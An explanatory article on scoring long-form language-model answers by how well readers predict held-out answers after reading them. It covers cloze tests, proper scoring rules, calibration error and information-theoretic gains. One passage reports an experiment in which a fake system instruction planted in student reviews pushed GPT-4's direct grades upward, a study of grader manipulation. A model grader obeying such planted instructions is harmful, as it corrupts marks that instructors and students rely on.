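# Scoring long-form model answers by what readers can predict after reading them

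## How reader-prediction tests work and where they came from

A reader-prediction test scores a long piece of writing by how well someone can answer questions after reading it. It works like a school comprehension exam, except that the mark goes to the text instead of the pupil. Researchers have used similar tests since the 1950s, first to grade the difficulty of prose and later to compare machine-written summaries. The newest use is to score reports, summaries and explanations written by language models, for which there is no single correct version to compare against.

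### The procedure

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the modern form of the test. A user sends a model a query, such as a request for a clinical note on a patient, and the model writes a long response, called the generation. Later, a reader, who may be a person or another model, uses the generation to answer a related question, such as what condition the patient has. The reader answers with a forecast that gives each possibility a probability, such as 20% for condition A and 80% for condition B. A scoring rule then compares the forecast with the truth.

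The question has to be held out, meaning the writer of the generation never saw it. A writer who knows the questions can answer them in the first line and neglect everything else. Questions can be held out to different degrees. Band and colleagues made each query by having a model rewrite a trivia question as a request for a paragraph on the same subject, so the writer had a fair idea of what the question would be.

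The tester also needs to know how the reader would have answered without reading the generation. The usual control is a no-text baseline, which is the reader's score on the same questions without the generation. The gain is the reader's score with the generation minus this baseline. Band and colleagues instead told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the correct answer, which takes less work but is effective only as far as readers can do it.

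Take an invented case. A resident of a small town asks a model for a briefing on the town's new water main. The model has the council's minutes and the contractor's notes to work from, and it writes:

> The council voted in March to replace the cast-iron main, which dates from the 1950s. Most of the leakage came from the stretch under the market square, so work started there in May. The budget is £4 million. The project is on schedule and the square will reopen by the end of September.

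Someone with the same minutes and notes writes three questions without showing them to the model. A reader forecasts the answers before and after reading the briefing, and the tester waits until October to mark the forecasts.

| Question | Forecast without the briefing | Forecast with it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which stretch leaked most: market square, station, riverside or hospital? | 25% on each | 95% on the market square | Market square |
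| Which material was the old main: cast iron, copper or plastic? | 90% on cast iron | 99% on cast iron | Cast iron |
| Will the square reopen by the end of September? | 50% yes | 95% yes | No |

Nearly all of the briefing's credit comes from the question about the leaks, where the reader had no idea, read one sentence and got it right. The question about the pipe adds almost nothing to the score, even though the reader finishes at 99%, because anyone who knows a little about old plumbing would have guessed cast iron. On the reopening date, the briefing left an undecided reader confident and wrong, which is worse than having read nothing. If the contractor's notes mentioned a late delivery of pipe and the model left it out, adding a clause about the delivery might have moved the reader to 35% and turned the loss into a modest gain. Whether the briefing comes out ahead depends on how heavily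 the scoring rule penalizes one confident error.

### What other methods leave out

The oldest automatic approach compares a text with a reference written by a person. ROUGE, the usual measure, counts the words and short runs of words that the two share. Changing "September" to "November" in the briefing would barely affect its overlap with any reference, but it would reverse the reader's last forecast. The problem is worse for long texts, because two good reports on the same subject can share very little wording.

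Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE and eleven other automatic metrics on pairs of long answers to the same question, measuring how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. On the pairs judged by experts in seven fields, ROUGE matched the expert's choice 58% of the time, while always picking the longer answer matched it 68% of the time. The best metric, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on human preferences, reached 69%, compared with roughly 80% agreement among the experts. The model-written answers also came from GPT-3, so the percentages are out of date. *GEIS* (2026), which describes a system for writing long articles, still makes the complaint about references, on the ground that an article can be valid under several different outlines.

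Fact checking claim by claim needs no reference text. A method such as FActScore splits a text into single claims, checks each one against a trusted source and reports the share that are true. This catches errors, but it misses omissions such as the late delivery that the briefing left out, and a writer can score well by sticking to safe generalities. Band and colleagues saw this in model-written biographies. A model they had only taught to imitate hedged summaries scored as more accurate than one they had trained with reinforcement learning to be factually correct. This surprised them, and they attributed it to the first model making claims that were less precise but still true. A reader with questions about dates and employers would probably have learned less from those claims. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) similarly argues that a single rate of factual correctness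 is not enough to evaluate a long report.

Ratings can cover any quality the instructions describe, and the rater is now often a language model. The rubric in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) has the model give marks from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and "reading experience". Such ratings give an opinion of whether a text is clear, but they don't test whether a reader learned anything from it.

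Such opinions are also easy to sway. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), reports that model judges, among other known faults, change their scores when the prompt changes slightly and give longer texts higher scores. According to work reviewed in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, headings, numbering and "evidence" labels can make a report look better organised without adding any support. The organisers of a shared task on judging long reports collected 640 reports to test whether evaluation methods can tell quality from fluency. But on some dimensions, the human scores used as the standard started from a language model's preliminary score, according to *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026).

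The problem with human raters is that they value different things. Xu and colleagues compared 50 justifications from their experts with 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier study. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times, while the crowdworkers cared more about brevity and specific detail. The experts also often disagreed with one another, and Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall quality score is not meaningful. Both groups gave the most weight to ease of understanding, which earlier research on long answers had never evaluated. A reader-prediction test measures this indirectly, since a reader who did not understand the text will predict badly. But it gives credit only for what its questions cover, so the other methods can still catch faults it misses, such as clumsy style.

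### From cloze to forecasts

Wilson Taylor published the ancestor of these tests in 1953. As McKamey (2006) recounts in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, Taylor deleted words from a passage, at random or at regular intervals, and had people fill in the blanks. If several people could restore the words, the passage was considered easy to read. (Given "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", almost anyone supplies "ducks".) Taylor named the procedure cloze, after "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for how people complete a familiar but unfinished pattern. Because the deletions were mechanical, nobody had to decide what was worth asking, whereas the examiner in an ordinary sentence-completion exam chooses blanks to test particular points of knowledge. Taylor drew this contrast in a passage quoted in Matuschak's notes on *"Cloze Procedure": A New Tool for Measuring Readability*.

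By 1956 Taylor was also proposing cloze as a measure of comprehension, reasoning that a readable passage is an understandable one. Later researchers were less sure. Many of the blanks fall on words like "the" and "of", which readers can restore from grammar alone. If cloze scores measure whether readers followed the argument, they should fall when the sentences are out of order, so several teams scrambled the sentences to see whether the blanks became harder to fill. McKamey cites three studies in which they did and three that found no significant difference.

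Prior knowledge was an early concern. Taylor (1957), in *"Cloze" readability scores as indices of individual differences in comprehension and aptitude*, gave cloze passages in a before-and-after design alongside a pretest of knowledge. People who did well on the cloze passages also tended to do well on the pretest and on a military aptitude test, so a cloze score reflects the reader as well as the passage.

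Once machines began to shorten documents, researchers tested readers with comprehension questions instead of fill-in-the-blank tests. Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, found no difference in comprehension between people who read an original document and people who read extracts made by a simple program. They concluded that the extracts could be equally informative, but a test too weak to show a difference would have given the same result. Usefully, their design also included a group of questions that people had to answer without any text.

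In 2012, Johansson, Danielsson and Jönsson ran a similar experiment with 60 students (*Human evaluation of extraction based summaries*), using passages from the Swedish university admission test and machine extracts 30% as long. The students averaged 2.62 correct answers per passage after reading the original, 2.2 after reading the extract and 1.3 when guessing without a text, and all of these differences were significant. Johansson and colleagues put the information lost at only about 10%, which appears to be a share of all the questions asked. But reading the original added 1.32 correct answers over guessing, while reading the extract added 0.9, so the gain from the extract was about a third smaller. The students also saw the questions before the text, so they could search it for the answers.

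In SUMMAC, the US government's 1998 evaluation of summarising software, one task had an explicit rule that the systems writing the summaries received documents and topics but not the questions (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999, *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*). For the topic of prison overcrowding, one question asked for the name of each overcrowded facility. Assessors compared each summary with an answer key and marked every answer as correct, partially correct or missing. No readers were quizzed, so the scores showed whether a summary contained the information, but not whether a reader would find it. The highest-scoring summaries were the least shortened, at 35 to 40% of the source's length. In a separate task, professional information analysts read summaries or full texts and decided whether each document was relevant to a topic. They took 33 seconds with a summary and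 59 with the full text, at nearly the same accuracy.

Later tests replaced human readers with software. In *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) gave a question-answering program only a summary of an article and had it fill in names missing from human-written highlights of the same article. The summary's score is the percentage of names the program gets right. For one football story, a summary that covered some new contracts but omitted two players' fines scored 33%, and one that included the fines scored 100%. Human-written summaries averaged only 85.5%, presumably because the program makes mistakes.

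The scores tracked human marks about as well as ROUGE did, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.60 for the best ROUGE variant, but only on the one group of topics in a standard benchmark whose summaries mention enough names to ask about. On a wider set of topics, *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) found that question-answering metrics were worse than ROUGE at ranking individual summaries. The format has spread anyway. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) uses sub-questions to grade the documents a system retrieves before it writes, based on whether they contain the answers. *ReLay* (2026) still uses human readers, who read plain-language summaries of medical research, answer comprehension questions and rate the text.

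These tests mark a reader's answer right or wrong, so a text that leaves its reader 51% sure of the correct option scores the same as one that leaves its reader 99% sure. In 2024, Band and colleagues asked for probabilities instead because they wanted to train a model to state its confidence reliably, and so needed to measure how strongly the reader believed each answer. Under their scoring, a text that conveys well-founded doubt can score higher than one that conveys a confident guess.

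### What the reader predicts

Most of the questions so far are about facts that a source already contains. These questions are easy to write, their answer key exists before the model generates its text, and a perfect text can make the reader certain of the answers. But readers, especially language models, may already know the answers, and any errors in the source carry over into the key. If the council's minutes are wrong about the pipe, a briefing that repeats the mistake gets credit for it.

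The reopening of the market square is a different sort of target because it is still unresolved when the reader makes the forecast. Nobody can leak or remember the answer, but the tester has to wait for it. Luck also affects the score. A briefing that leads its readers to a well-judged 70% forecast will still look bad three times in ten, when the event goes the other way, so testers need many such questions to judge fairly.

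A model's answer may also be about the model itself. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. The reader predicts what the model would do with the same application if the income were doubled, and the tester runs the model to check. Researchers call the reader's success at such predictions simulatability. Answer keys are easy to produce because the tester can run the model on as many new cases as the budget allows.

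Band and colleagues assume that, given the question, the true answer does not depend on the query or the generation. This is safe for a question about cast-iron pipe, but it may fail when readers predict a model's own decisions. If the model's explanation is still in its input when the second application arrives, the model may decide in line with that explanation. The reader will then have correctly predicted behaviour that the explanation caused.

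## Scoring the reader's forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the true answer into a number. If that number is just the probability the reader put on the true answer, readers can raise their expected score by overstating their confidence. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% yes scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. A reader who believes 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting it, and 0.8 by claiming to be certain. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this kind of rule improper.

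A scoring rule is proper if readers cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than their true probabilities, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to 1950, when Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy first stated the definition clearly in 1956.

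### The log, Brier and spherical scores

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer, measured in bits when the base is 2. A reader who gave the true answer a probability of 100% scores 0, a reader who gave it 50% scores −1, and a reader who gave it 25% scores −2.

The Brier score is a squared error, so lower is better. If the reader puts probability r on yes, the score is (1 − r)² when the answer is yes and r² when it is no. For a question with several options, the usual version adds up the squared errors on all of them. On a yes-or-no question, that version gives twice the simple score, so two papers can report different Brier scores for the same forecasts.

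The spherical score, which came from psychology in the 1960s, divides the probability the reader gave the true answer by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. A forecast of 80% yes and 20% no scores 0.97 if the answer is yes and 0.24 if it is no.

For a yes-or-no question, a few lines of algebra show why honesty pays. Let p be the reader's true probability of yes and r the one they report. The expected log score is

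p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r).

Its slope is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive while r is below p, zero when r equals p and negative above it. The reader therefore does best by reporting p. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what the reader reports, so the total is lowest when r equals p. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains the spherical score geometrically. The expected score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the vectors of reported and true probabilities, so it is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

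On questions with more than two options, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability the reader gave the correct answer. That suits open questions, where nobody can list every wrong answer in advance. The probabilities must add up to 1, because otherwise a reader could score perfectly by putting 100% on every answer. In Band and colleagues' training, the reader was a small model that gave each candidate answer a separate probability, so the total might not be 1. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the total's distance from 1, and proved that the rule is strictly proper again if the penalty's weight is above 1.

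Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer is correct. It is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. A reader who is 80% sure of an answer gets the same accuracy score by reporting 51%, 80% or 99%. Under the log score, the penalty for a 51% forecast is 0.97 bits if it is right and 1.03 if it is wrong, while the penalty for a 99% forecast is 0.01 bits if it is right and 6.64 if it is wrong.

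*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents to forecast real events. Rescaling the rewards within each group of attempts, a common step in the training method used, made the agents' probabilities worse but left the accuracy of their top answers largely unchanged, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### A worked case

Suppose a reader starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, reads a model's answer and moves to 80% yes. The table shows the gain under each rule, with the sign of the Brier score flipped so that a positive gain means the forecast improved.

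| | Log gain (bits) | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is yes | +0.68 | +0.21 |
| The answer is no | −1.32 | −0.39 |
| Expected, if the true probability is 80% | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Expected, if the true probability is 50% | −0.32 | −0.09 |

The log entries are log₂(0.8/0.5) and log₂(0.2/0.5), and the Brier entries are 0.25 − 0.04 and 0.25 − 0.64. If 80% is the true probability, the expected log gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. Averaged over many questions, the log gain measures mutual information when the reader's probabilities are correct. The loss from a move in the wrong direction is about twice the gain from a move in the right one. A text that moves readers from 50% to 80% therefore has to move them in the right direction about two times in three for the average gain to reach zero.

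The same arithmetic gives the score for the briefing on the town's water main. The reader gains 1.93 bits on where the leaks were and 0.14 on the pipe's material but loses 3.32 on the reopening date, for a net loss of 1.26 bits. The Brier score, summed over all the options, is also worse than for guessing, by 0.54, assuming the reader splits the leftover probability evenly. Accuracy is slightly better than guessing, because the reader gets two questions right after reading and would have averaged 1.75 by guessing.

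Proper rules can also disagree with each other. If the reader had come away 85% sure of the September date instead of 95%, the log score would put the briefing ahead by 0.33 bits, while the Brier score would still put it behind by 0.18. The log penalty for a wrong forecast rises steeply near certainty, so lowering the reader's confidence by ten points reduces it substantially. Waghmare and Ziegel note that all proper rules put a perfect forecaster first, but that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Testers should therefore have a reason for the rule they choose, and choose it before they see the results.

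### The writer's incentive

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Here the forecaster is the reader, so the writer affects the score only through how the reader uses the text. If readers adopt the probabilities stated in the text, a writer who believes 70% does best by writing 70%.

Now suppose the reader discounts what the text claims and moves only halfway from 50% to the stated figure. An honest 70% leaves this reader at 60%, so the writer has to write 90% to bring the reader to 70%. Even a stated 100% brings the reader only to 75%, so writers who believe 75%, 85% and 99% will all write 100%, and the reader can't tell their beliefs apart.

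The same exaggeration makes a less sceptical reader's forecasts worse. If the writer states 90% when the true probability is 70%, a reader who moves from 50% to 90% has an expected log gain of −0.10 bits and would do better not to read the text. If the writer had stated 70%, the expected gain would have been +0.12 bits.

Some evidence suggests that people do discount advice in this way. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had participants answer two-choice questions, such as which of two cities a photo shows, and then revise their answers after seeing advice labelled as coming from an AI. People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers modelled this behaviour to work out how the advice should overstate its confidence, then tested the overstated advice on new participants, 50 per task. In the American and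 British samples combined, people who saw the overstated advice were more accurate, and more confident in correct answers, than people who saw the original.

It is unclear how far this carries over to long texts. The advice was a marker on a slider, and it was usually better than the participants' own judgment. On paintings it was right 90% of the time, against 64% for people working alone, so almost anything that made people follow it would have helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. Still, training a writer against readers like these would reward exaggeration. Testers can check for exaggeration by comparing the probabilities stated in the text with the outcomes, separately from the reader's forecasts.

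A poor score can therefore come from the text or from the reader. Ye and colleagues split their agents' shortfall into two similar parts. The first is the gap between the best forecast that all the available evidence would support and the best forecast from what the agent had found. The second is the gap between that second forecast and the probabilities the agent reported. In a reader-prediction test, a text that omits a late delivery of pipe adds to the first gap, and a reader who shrugs off a clear statement adds to the second. Exaggerating the statement narrows the second gap for that reader but widens it for some others.

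### Infinite losses and decision thresholds

The log score gives an infinite penalty to a reader who assigns the true answer a probability of zero, which makes the average over the whole test infinite too. Band and colleagues trained their model with the log score but dropped it for evaluation, because both human and simulated readers can rule out the correct answer. Dimitriadis and colleagues show the same problem in real solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log score.

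The common remedy is to set a floor on the probabilities. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, limits every probability to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking the logarithm. The choice of floor greatly affects the results. Against a 50% baseline, a reader who gives the true outcome zero probability loses 19 bits with a floor of 0.000001 and 9 bits with a floor of 0.001. Each move like the one in the worked case gains an expected 0.28 bits, so it takes about 68 of them to make up for the first loss and 32 for the second.

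A floor also makes the scoring rule improper when there are many options, as Ye and colleagues point out. Suppose the floor is one in a thousand and a reader believes each of twenty unlikely options has half that probability. Reporting zero for all twenty doesn't lower the reader's score, since those options are scored at the floor either way, and the reader can move the spare 1% to the most likely option. The reader gains only about 0.014 bits, so a floor does little harm if testers state it and check that their results hold with a different one.

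Errors in the answer key cause a related problem. If the key is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions, a reader who is 99.9% sure of the truth should report about 98%, because forecasts are scored against the key. A reader who reported 99.9% would lose about 10 bits on each question where the key is wrong.

A bounded rule such as the Brier score avoids infinite penalties. The worst possible Brier score on a yes-or-no question is 1. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score on principle, because under it, giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin". His objection is fair for a quiz but less convincing for a safety report, whose readers may need to tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the log score when such differences matter.

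Decision theory offers a more systematic way to choose. For example, a stallholder might have to decide whether to count on the market square reopening or rent a pitch elsewhere. If wrongly counting on the square would cost twice as much as renting unnecessarily, the stallholder should count on it only if the probability of reopening is above two thirds. In general, if the first mistake costs θ/(1 − θ) times as much as the second, the threshold is θ. A text that raises the stallholder's probability from 50% to 80% therefore changes the decision, though it wouldn't for someone with a threshold of 90%.

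Every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of the losses at such thresholds, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score puts far more weight on those near 0% and 100%. In the worked case, the Brier gain of 0.21 equals the total reduction in loss for decision-makers with thresholds between 50% and 80%, because only they would act differently.

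Testers who don't know what readers will use a text for can plot the readers' average loss at every threshold, on a chart called a Murphy diagram. If one writer's readers have the lower loss at every threshold, that writer does better under any proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, which text is better depends on the decision the reader has to make.

### Calibration error

Having set the log score aside, Band and colleagues evaluated their readers mainly by expected calibration error, or ECE, alongside accuracy. It measures how far a reader's confidence is from the share of answers that turn out right. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins by the probability of the top answer (Band and colleagues used 20 bins for question answering with simulated readers and 10 elsewhere) and computes

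ECE = sum over bins of (share of all questions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A perfect ECE is zero, but a reader can reach it without telling likely answers from unlikely ones. Imagine two readers who each get 70 of 100 questions right. The first says 70% every time, and so has an ECE of zero. The second says 90% on half of the questions and gets 44 of those 50 right, then says 50% on the other half and gets 26 right. The second reader's ECE is worse, at 0.02, although only this reader indicates which answers to trust more. Band and colleagues knew of this problem and also plotted accuracy against confidence to check that their readers used a wide range of probabilities.

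A proper score correctly ranks the second reader above the first. For the yes-or-no event "the top answer is correct", the first reader's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.178, where lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues split such a score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty in the questions. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the first reader and 0.0004 − 0.0324 + 0.21 for the second. The second reader is slightly less well calibrated but much better at telling good answers from bad.

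Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error. They describe a forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between one third and two thirds. No two forecasts are the same, so without bins each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least one third. Someone who says 50% every time gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

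Their alternative picks a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and divides the forecasts into those below it and those above. In each group, it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the total. The final error is the sum of the two squares, scaled for sample size and averaged over all cut-offs. Forecasters cannot, on average, reduce this error by misreporting. However, the measure covers only yes-or-no forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that applying such a measure to the confidence in the top answer, which Band and colleagues binned, restores the incentive to misreport. It is safer to rank writers by a proper score and use calibration to find out why one of them did badly.

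### Scoring texts directly

Another line of work treats the text itself as the forecast, without a reader. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) presents such a method for university courses in which students review one another's homework. The instructor also reviews some submissions, and those reviews serve as the true answers.

A language model first summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the induction step is correct. It then marks whether each instructor review agrees with each point, which shows how common each fault is. Next, the model reads a student's review and records agreement, disagreement or silence on each point. A proper scoring rule compares the student's entries with the instructor's, treating silence on a point as a forecast equal to how often the instructor's reviews agree with it.

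The scoring rule is V-shaped, meaning that the expected score is lowest for someone who knows nothing and rises as they learn more, whichever way the evidence points. Suppose that 20% of submissions have a faulty induction step. Under the version of the rule in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a student who doesn't mention the step scores 0.5. A student who reports the fault scores 1 if it is there and 0.375 if it isn't, and one who says the step is fine scores 0.625 if right and 0 if wrong. Guessing is no better than silence, because always reporting the fault averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, and always denying it also averages 0.5.

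The guarantee assumes, among other things, that students know the usual frequency of each fault, and that on any point they either know the truth or know nothing beyond that frequency. Wu and Hartline call these know-it-or-not beliefs. A student who is 30% sure of a fault breaks the second assumption. That student would score 0.56 on average by reporting the fault as certain, which is more than by saying nothing, so the rule encourages students to state confidently what they think is probably false. That may be tolerable in homework reviews, where students rarely hedge, but it would be a serious flaw in scoring a report whose value lies in its stated doubts.

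The language model also has to read correctly. Wu and Hartline prove that the rule is proper if the model always does. According to Lu and colleagues, it is enough for the model to read the instructor's reviews correctly and to be more likely right than wrong about each point in a student's review. If the model makes arbitrary errors, a weaker result still holds: students who haven't looked at the homework cannot expect to score higher than they would by answering "I don't know", whatever they write.

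By contrast, the scores GPT-4 gave when asked directly were easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to each review asking for a slightly higher mark, they rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. On unaltered reviews, the direct scores matched the instructor's ranking of students better than the proper rule did in two of three classes. But the most consistent version of the proper rule matched the students' overall grades better in all three, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 against 0.43 to 0.58. These differences are uncertain because the classes had only 12 to 24 students each.

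Lu and colleagues searched among proper scoring rules for the one whose scores came closest to the instructor's, adjusting six numbers for each summary point. The fitted rule gave little weight to points about clarity and more to whether the algorithm's logic was correct. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted rule. Its mean squared error was 1.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.7 for giving every review the average mark. The data included only 516 reviews over 22 assignments, or about 23 per assignment, which is not much for fitting a rule with so many adjustable numbers.

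Both methods need a trusted text on the same subject and enough similar texts to estimate how common each point is. These are available in a course with an instructor, but usually not to someone evaluating a one-off report, who can get questions with known answers much more easily.

### Error bars

If a test has six questions on each of 30 generations, its 180 questions carry less information than 180 independent ones, because the clarity of a generation affects the reader's scores on all six of its questions. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of questions per generation and ρ is the correlation between scores on the same generation. *GYROval* (2026) applies the formula to language-model evaluation. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, so the 180 questions carry as much information as 180/2.5 = 72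 independent ones.

Suppose the average gain is 0.20 bits and the gains on single questions have a standard deviation of 1 bit. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% margin is about ±0.15, and the gain looks real. If correlation between questions reduces their effective number to 72, the margin is ±0.23, and the interval around the gain includes zero.

Writing more questions about the same generations helps little. Going from six to twelve questions on each of the 30 generations would raise the effective number of questions only from 72 to 84, and it could not exceed 100 however many questions were added. Spreading the original 180 questions over 60 generations, with three on each, would raise it to about 112.

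The size of the correction varies a lot between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which use the correlations found within each group. The clustered error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

A simple way to get the same protection is to resample whole groups, instead of single questions, many times and measure how much the average varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this. Ye and colleagues resampled whole events because they had several forecasts of each.

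Thirty groups may still be too few. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard formulas fail on small clustered tests and proposes a Bayesian model that estimates a separate level of performance for each group. Extra readers don't solve the problem. If five people answer the same question about the same text, the tester should average their scores and count the average as one result.

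To compare two writers, the tester should give both the same queries and questions and analyse the difference in score on each question. Some questions are hard whoever wrote the text, and taking differences removes this shared difficulty. If the two writers' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the comparison. The differences still need to be clustered by query. For three or more writers, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered tests to a single model of all the scores.

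## Measuring what a text conveys in bits

Gains measured with the log score are in bits, the unit of information theory. If the reader's forecasts are perfect, the average gain equals the information that the text carries about the answers. Real readers make errors before and after reading, and these errors can make the measured gain lower or higher than that.

### From log gains to mutual information

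The entropy of an answer is the average log penalty for someone who forecasts it with the true probabilities. It is 1 bit for a question with two equally likely answers and 2 bits for a question with four. Reading a relevant text lowers the entropy on average, by an amount called the mutual information between the text and the answer.

Let q be the question, x the text and y the answer. An ideal reader gives the answer its true probability, which is p(y | q) before reading and p(y | x, q) afterwards. This reader's average log gain is

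I(X; Y | Q) = average of log₂ [p(y | x, q) / p(y | q)],

which is also the definition of mutual information, given the question. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) lists this among the properties that tie the log score to information theory.

A real reader reports other probabilities, b(y) before reading and r(y) afterwards. The cost of forecasting with the wrong probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

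KL(p ‖ r) = sum over answers of p(y) log₂ [p(y) / r(y)].

It is zero if the reader's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that it is exactly the gap between a forecaster's expected log penalty and the lowest possible one. The reader's penalty before reading minus the penalty afterwards therefore comes to

average gain = I(X; Y | Q) − average KL after reading + average KL before reading.

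Suppose many towns are replacing their water mains, and half will finish on time. Each town publishes a briefing, and half of the briefings are upbeat and half gloomy. The work finishes on time in 80% of the towns with an upbeat briefing and 20% of those with a gloomy one. After reading a town's briefing, an ideal reader changes the probability of an on-time finish from 50% to either 80% or 20%. The reader gains 0.28 bits on average, which is how much information a briefing conveys about whether the work will finish on time.

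Another reader trusts builders and starts at 80% for every town, which scores 0.32 bits worse than the correct 50%. After reading, this reader moves to 90% or 10%, which is slightly too sure and scores 0.06 bits worse than the correct forecast. The measured gain is 0.28 − 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.54 bits, nearly twice the 0.28 bits of information in the briefings.

A text with no information about the outcome can produce a gain in the same way. If every town published the same sentence saying that half of such projects run late, that sentence would have no mutual information with the outcome, because it doesn't distinguish one town from another. The trusting reader would still move from 80% to 50% and gain 0.32 bits. This reader does benefit, but one who already knew the rate would gain nothing.

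An ordinary factual question such as "What is the capital of Peru?" is an extreme case because it has only one answer. An ideal reader knows that answer in advance, so the mutual information is zero. A real reader gains only by correcting an earlier error. The gain therefore depends on both the text and the reader, and a tester who reports it should say who the reader was. The gain is also larger if the reader is a language model that guesses wildly without the text, since a large error before reading makes every text look informative.

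Some researchers use "information gain" for a quantity that can be computed without an answer key. In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure how much each retrieved passage reduces a model's uncertainty about the next words of its own answer, and use this to choose which passages to give the model. In one representative setting, this filtering improved the average overlap with the correct answers by 12 to 20% while cutting the text given to the model by more than three quarters.

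For an ideal reader, the average drop in uncertainty also equals the mutual information, but a real reader can become more certain while their predictions get worse. The earlier briefing on the water main left its reader 95% sure that the market square would reopen in September, which reduced their uncertainty by 0.71 bits. The forecast was wrong, so the reader's log score fell.

### What a rewrite can add

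Suppose an editor rewrites a text without learning anything more about its subject. According to the data-processing inequality, the new version cannot carry more information about the answer than the old one did. To see why, let x be the old version and z the new one, and split the information in the two together in both possible orders:

I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z),

with every term conditional on the question. Someone who has x learns nothing more about the answer from z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Z; Y) is at most I(X; Y).

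The inequality applies only if the editor has no other source. A language model that polishes a draft may add facts from its training, so the new version can carry more information than the draft. A briefing can therefore carry no more information about the leaks than the council's minutes, the contractor's notes and the model's own knowledge combined.

A rewrite that adds no information can raise the gain only by reducing the reader's error after reading. Clearer wording does this, and so does exaggeration if the reader discounts what texts claim.

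*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure of information that takes the reader's limits into account. Its starting example is an intercepted message about the enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, encrypting the message doesn't change how much information it carries about those plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. But the encrypted version is useless to a reader with limited computing power.

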